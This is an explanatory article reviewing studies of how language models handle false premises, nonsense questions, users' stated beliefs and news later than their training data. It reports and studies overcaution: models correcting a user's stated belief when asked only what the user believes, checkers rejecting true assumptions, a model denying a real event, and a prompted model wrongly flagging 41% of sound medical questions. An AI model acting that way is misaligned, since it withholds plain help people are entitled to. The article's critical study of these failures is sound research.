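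### Results on newer models

BullshitBench tests models on 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Arena, a platform for comparing models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 37%. Results across 88 configurations ranged from 2% to 91%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that models trained to solve problems may use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of questioning the problem.

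In May 2026, the benchmark's project page, *BullshitBench v2* by petergpt, added a chat version of GPT-5.5. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. An answer counts as a clear rejection only if the model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it. If the model points out the problem but then tries to help, the answer counts as a partial challenge.

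Noticing nonsense or a question about something that doesn't exist is also a different skill from correcting a misconception, because there is no correct version for the model to have learned. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a deployed language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions based on false premises, such as a request for a property of a nonexistent entity. The model gave a confident answer to 69.1% of them, 42.7 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model and 56.4 more than a Llama model. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. A model that rarely objects to valid questions may therefore rarely object to any question, so a test needs both valid and false-premise questions to measure whether the model can distinguish them.

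## When correcting the user is the mistake

A model that objected to every question would catch every false assumption, but it would be no help with the many questions that assume nothing false. Even a model that objected only to false claims would often correct people needlessly, because people also repeat false claims to report what someone believes, to tell a story or to reason from a hypothesis. A model may also treat a true claim as false because the claim became true after the model's training data ended.

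### Acknowledging a false belief

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking it what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about his belief, not about brains. According to Zou, the model instead asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. A tutor who did this would have trouble helping a student, because a tutor first needs to establish what the student has misunderstood.

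Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on such questions in a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Dolan (2025) describes the test in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. The researchers collected 1,000 sentences from ten subjects. Half were facts confirmed by sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were versions with key details changed to make them false. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. A model that checks whether X is true will be right only by luck when it is, and wrong when it isn't.

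When asked to confirm that a user held a belief the user had just stated, GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time if the belief was true and 64.4% if it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models could usually tell true sentences from false ones. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that they were right about 91% of the time for both when asked simply whether a sentence was true. But whether a belief was true also affected the models' answers about whether the user held it, which is a separate question. The summary in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* mistakenly says that the models failed to correct false beliefs, when correcting them was the error.

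The models were much better at acknowledging a false belief when it was someone else's. Newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs attributed to people such as "Mary", but only 62.6% of those the user stated in the first person.

One possible reason is that few people state a belief and then immediately ask whether they hold it, so a model might treat the question as a clumsy way of asking whether the belief is correct. The same question about Mary looks more like a reading exercise, so a model has less reason to reinterpret it. Changing the question to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests that models may be relying on superficial patterns, but people can also use "really" to ask someone to reconsider. The answer options also leave out what may be the best reply, "yes, though it's a myth". The test therefore shows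 that models fail to answer the literal question, but it may overstate how often they would fail a user who clearly wants a belief noted down.

### How the wording of the belief matters

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with 10 open-weight models and 18 expressions of belief. Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones ranged from +50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" to −14.7 for "I seriously doubt".

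The negative gap is good evidence that the models were checking facts. If X is false, the user is right to doubt it, and a model that checks X will answer "yes", which happens to be correct. If X is true, the doubt looks mistaken and the model wrongly answers "no". A general reluctance to say "yes" when the prompt contains a false claim would not produce a negative gap.

The large gap for "I vaguely remember" is partly excusable, because people normally use "remember" only for things that happened. Someone who seems to remember locking a door they left unlocked does not, strictly speaking, remember locking it. But the gap for "I am certain" was nearly as large, at 49 points, and the same excuse doesn't apply there because people can be certain of things that are false.

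In a sample of 9,000 written answers, 43% mainly checked whether the user's claim was true. For example, a user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the answer was "no". When the claim was false, answers that mainly checked it were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers.

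That comparison alone can't show that checking causes the errors, since some prompts might encourage both. Nguyen and Salim therefore added to the prompt one sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 10 models.

| Expression | True claims, no instruction | False claims, no instruction | False, must check | False, may check | False, must not check |
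|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 86.2 | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 83.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 79.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 54.4 | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three instructions mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief, so a reminder of the topic can't explain why their effects differed so much. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the models can report a belief but answer a different question by default. The default varies between models. When the prompt used "believe" and included no instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of the false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. The instruction not to check raised Qwen's figure to 96%. Nguyen and Salim point out that this instruction could also suppress corrections that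 a user needs, and they tested it only in single exchanges.

They also tried to reduce the checking by subtracting a constant from the model's attention scores for the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. An attention weight is proportional to e^score, so subtracting 2 cuts attention to the claim, relative to the rest of the text, to e⁻², or about 14%, of its original value. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging whether the same kind of claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. It made little difference in most of the other models. Chen and colleagues had restored missing corrections by doing roughly the opposite, giving the false claim more influence on the reply. Applying their method to every prompt might therefore make belief reports worse, though nobody has tested this.

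### Saying something without asserting it

People can use a false sentence in fiction or in a hypothesis without claiming that it is true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models take this into account, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but it is absurd to assert because asserting that it is raining implies that one believes it. It isn't absurd if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and then adding the second half as a comment.

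The researchers asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense. The models accepted them more often when the speaker was reading them aloud than when she was asserting them, by 53 percentage points with written reasoning and 40 without. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The reading context also did little to raise acceptance of a sentence of the same absurd form that wasn't on the worksheet, so the models were mostly responding to the act of reading.

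Some models in the experiment named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models work out what the speaker believes. There is no such rule for a novel, so to continue a scene in which a doctor promises to unlock the patient's idle brain, a model has to infer from the text that the doctor's claim belongs to the story.

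When a user poses a false premise as a hypothesis, refusing to reason from it can keep a model from explaining why it is false. Suppose a student asks what would happen to stroke patients if people really used only 10% of their brains. If the other 90% did nothing, most small strokes should be harmless. They aren't, which is a good argument against the myth, but a model that only replied "that's a myth" wouldn't give it.

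### News later than the training text

In January 2026, hours after a US military raid on Venezuela, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded the country and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Both events had happened, but the free version of ChatGPT replied that they hadn't, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2024, so the model couldn't have learned about the raid from it. But having no record of an event is different from having evidence that it didn't happen. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* disputes that the training date explains the error. If it did, the answers would have been out of date every time, but the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that they weren't. A chatbot that can search the web can check the claim, provided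 the model treats it as unknown instead of false.

*RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much less accurate at fact-checking claims more recent than their training text. A model that can't search would do better to say that it has no record of a recent event and that things may have changed.

### Checkers that reject true assumptions

To catch false presuppositions, developers often have a model list what a question assumes, check each assumption and then write an answer based on the results. Wang and colleagues found that the checking step is the main reason such methods give worse answers to ordinary questions. They tested that step separately on assumptions already known to be true or false.

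| Checker | Subject | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer | 93% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Cancer | 98% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with all source documents | Cancer | 100% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Simple facts | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | Simple facts | 93.7% | 76.3% |

A program that always answered "false" would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth, and Qwen came close to those scores. The researchers conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. A model makes the same mistake when it denies a recent event because the event isn't in its training text.

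According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model's ordinary confidence can indicate whether its attempted answer is correct, but not whether the question was sound. On questions with naturally occurring false presuppositions, detectors trained on the model's output scored 0.50 to 0.54, little better than guessing. A probe on the model's internal activations recovered much of the missing information, so the weakness may lie partly in how developers use the model.

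Instructions to be careful can also produce false alarms. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write patient questions with false presuppositions based on common cancer myths, then asked physicians to check them. In one question, a family has heard that advanced lymphoma won't be treated. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhu et al. report that a model prompted to catch such errors wrongly flagged 41% of questions that contained no false presuppositions, and its performance on other medical tests fell by 10% in relative terms.

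Even physicians can find it hard to say what counts as a false presupposition. The physicians rejected 303 of the 888 questions they reviewed. For some, the proposed correction was that surgery isn't the only option, but a doctor had already decided that the patient would have surgery. Others left out important details, such as the patient's age. One question that stayed in the test was how often a man with melanoma should have his skin examined. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or internal organs. That is useful to know, but asking about skin examinations doesn't clearly presuppose otherwise.

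### Why a good checker can mostly be wrong

False alarms do more harm when false assumptions are rare. Suppose a checker objects to 90% of the questions that contain a false assumption and to 10% of those that don't. If 50 of 1,000 questions contain one, the checker makes 45 justified objections. But it also objects to 95 of the 950 sound questions, so about two-thirds of its objections are wrong. It handles 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, while a model that never objected would handle 950.

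If b is the share of questions with a false assumption, c the share of these that the checker catches and f the share of sound questions it challenges, then

share of objections that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb).

The table keeps c at 90% and f at 10% and varies only b.

| False assumptions per 1,000 questions | Justified objections | Wrong objections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
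| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 130 | 117 | 87 | 43% |
| 250 | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The same checker does very well on a test in which half the questions contain a false assumption and poorly where such questions are rare. It does even worse if it checks several assumptions per question. If each question has three true assumptions and the checker has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each one, it would challenge 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound questions.

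To estimate the real rate, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. (With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be 8% or 20%.) They then scored answers from 1 to 5 and combined the average for questions with false presuppositions, V_F, with the average for sound ones, V_T:

overall score = 0.13 · V_F + 0.87 · V_T.

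Under this formula, a method that loses 0.1 points on sound questions has to gain about 0.67 points on the others to keep the same overall score. None of the methods tested scored higher overall than simply asking the model to answer.

But the formula gives every mistake the same weight. Needlessly questioning a sound assumption about a film wastes a few seconds, while failing to tell a family that advanced lymphoma is treatable could lead to a death. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of false assumptions may also be higher in medicine, where many people who ask questions know little about the subject.

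### Truth and use

The costs can be made explicit. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, h the harm if a false claim goes uncorrected, k the cost of interrupting the user at all, and w the extra cost of "correcting" something true. An objection is worthwhile if

p · h > k + (1 − p) · w.

For the lymphoma question, one might set h at 100, k at 1 and w at 5. The model should then speak up if the assumption has more than about a 6% chance of being false. For the doctor's line in the novel, h is close to zero, so an objection isn't worthwhile even if the claim is certainly false. A flyer for a memory course can contain the same sentence, but its readers may believe it and pay for the course, so h is much larger.

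When a model is asked what a user believes, it can usually answer and also correct the belief. It can say that the user believes the figure is 10% and add that research contradicts this. The correction is less disruptive after the answer, and it is worth adding if the user seems likely to rely on the claim. A note-taking assistant asked to record what a patient believes has less reason to add a correction, because the doctor who reads the note needs the belief as the patient expressed it.

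Even a perfectly accurate truth signal inside the model could supply only p. The other quantities depend on who will read the reply and what they will do with it, which the model has to infer from the rest of the conversation.
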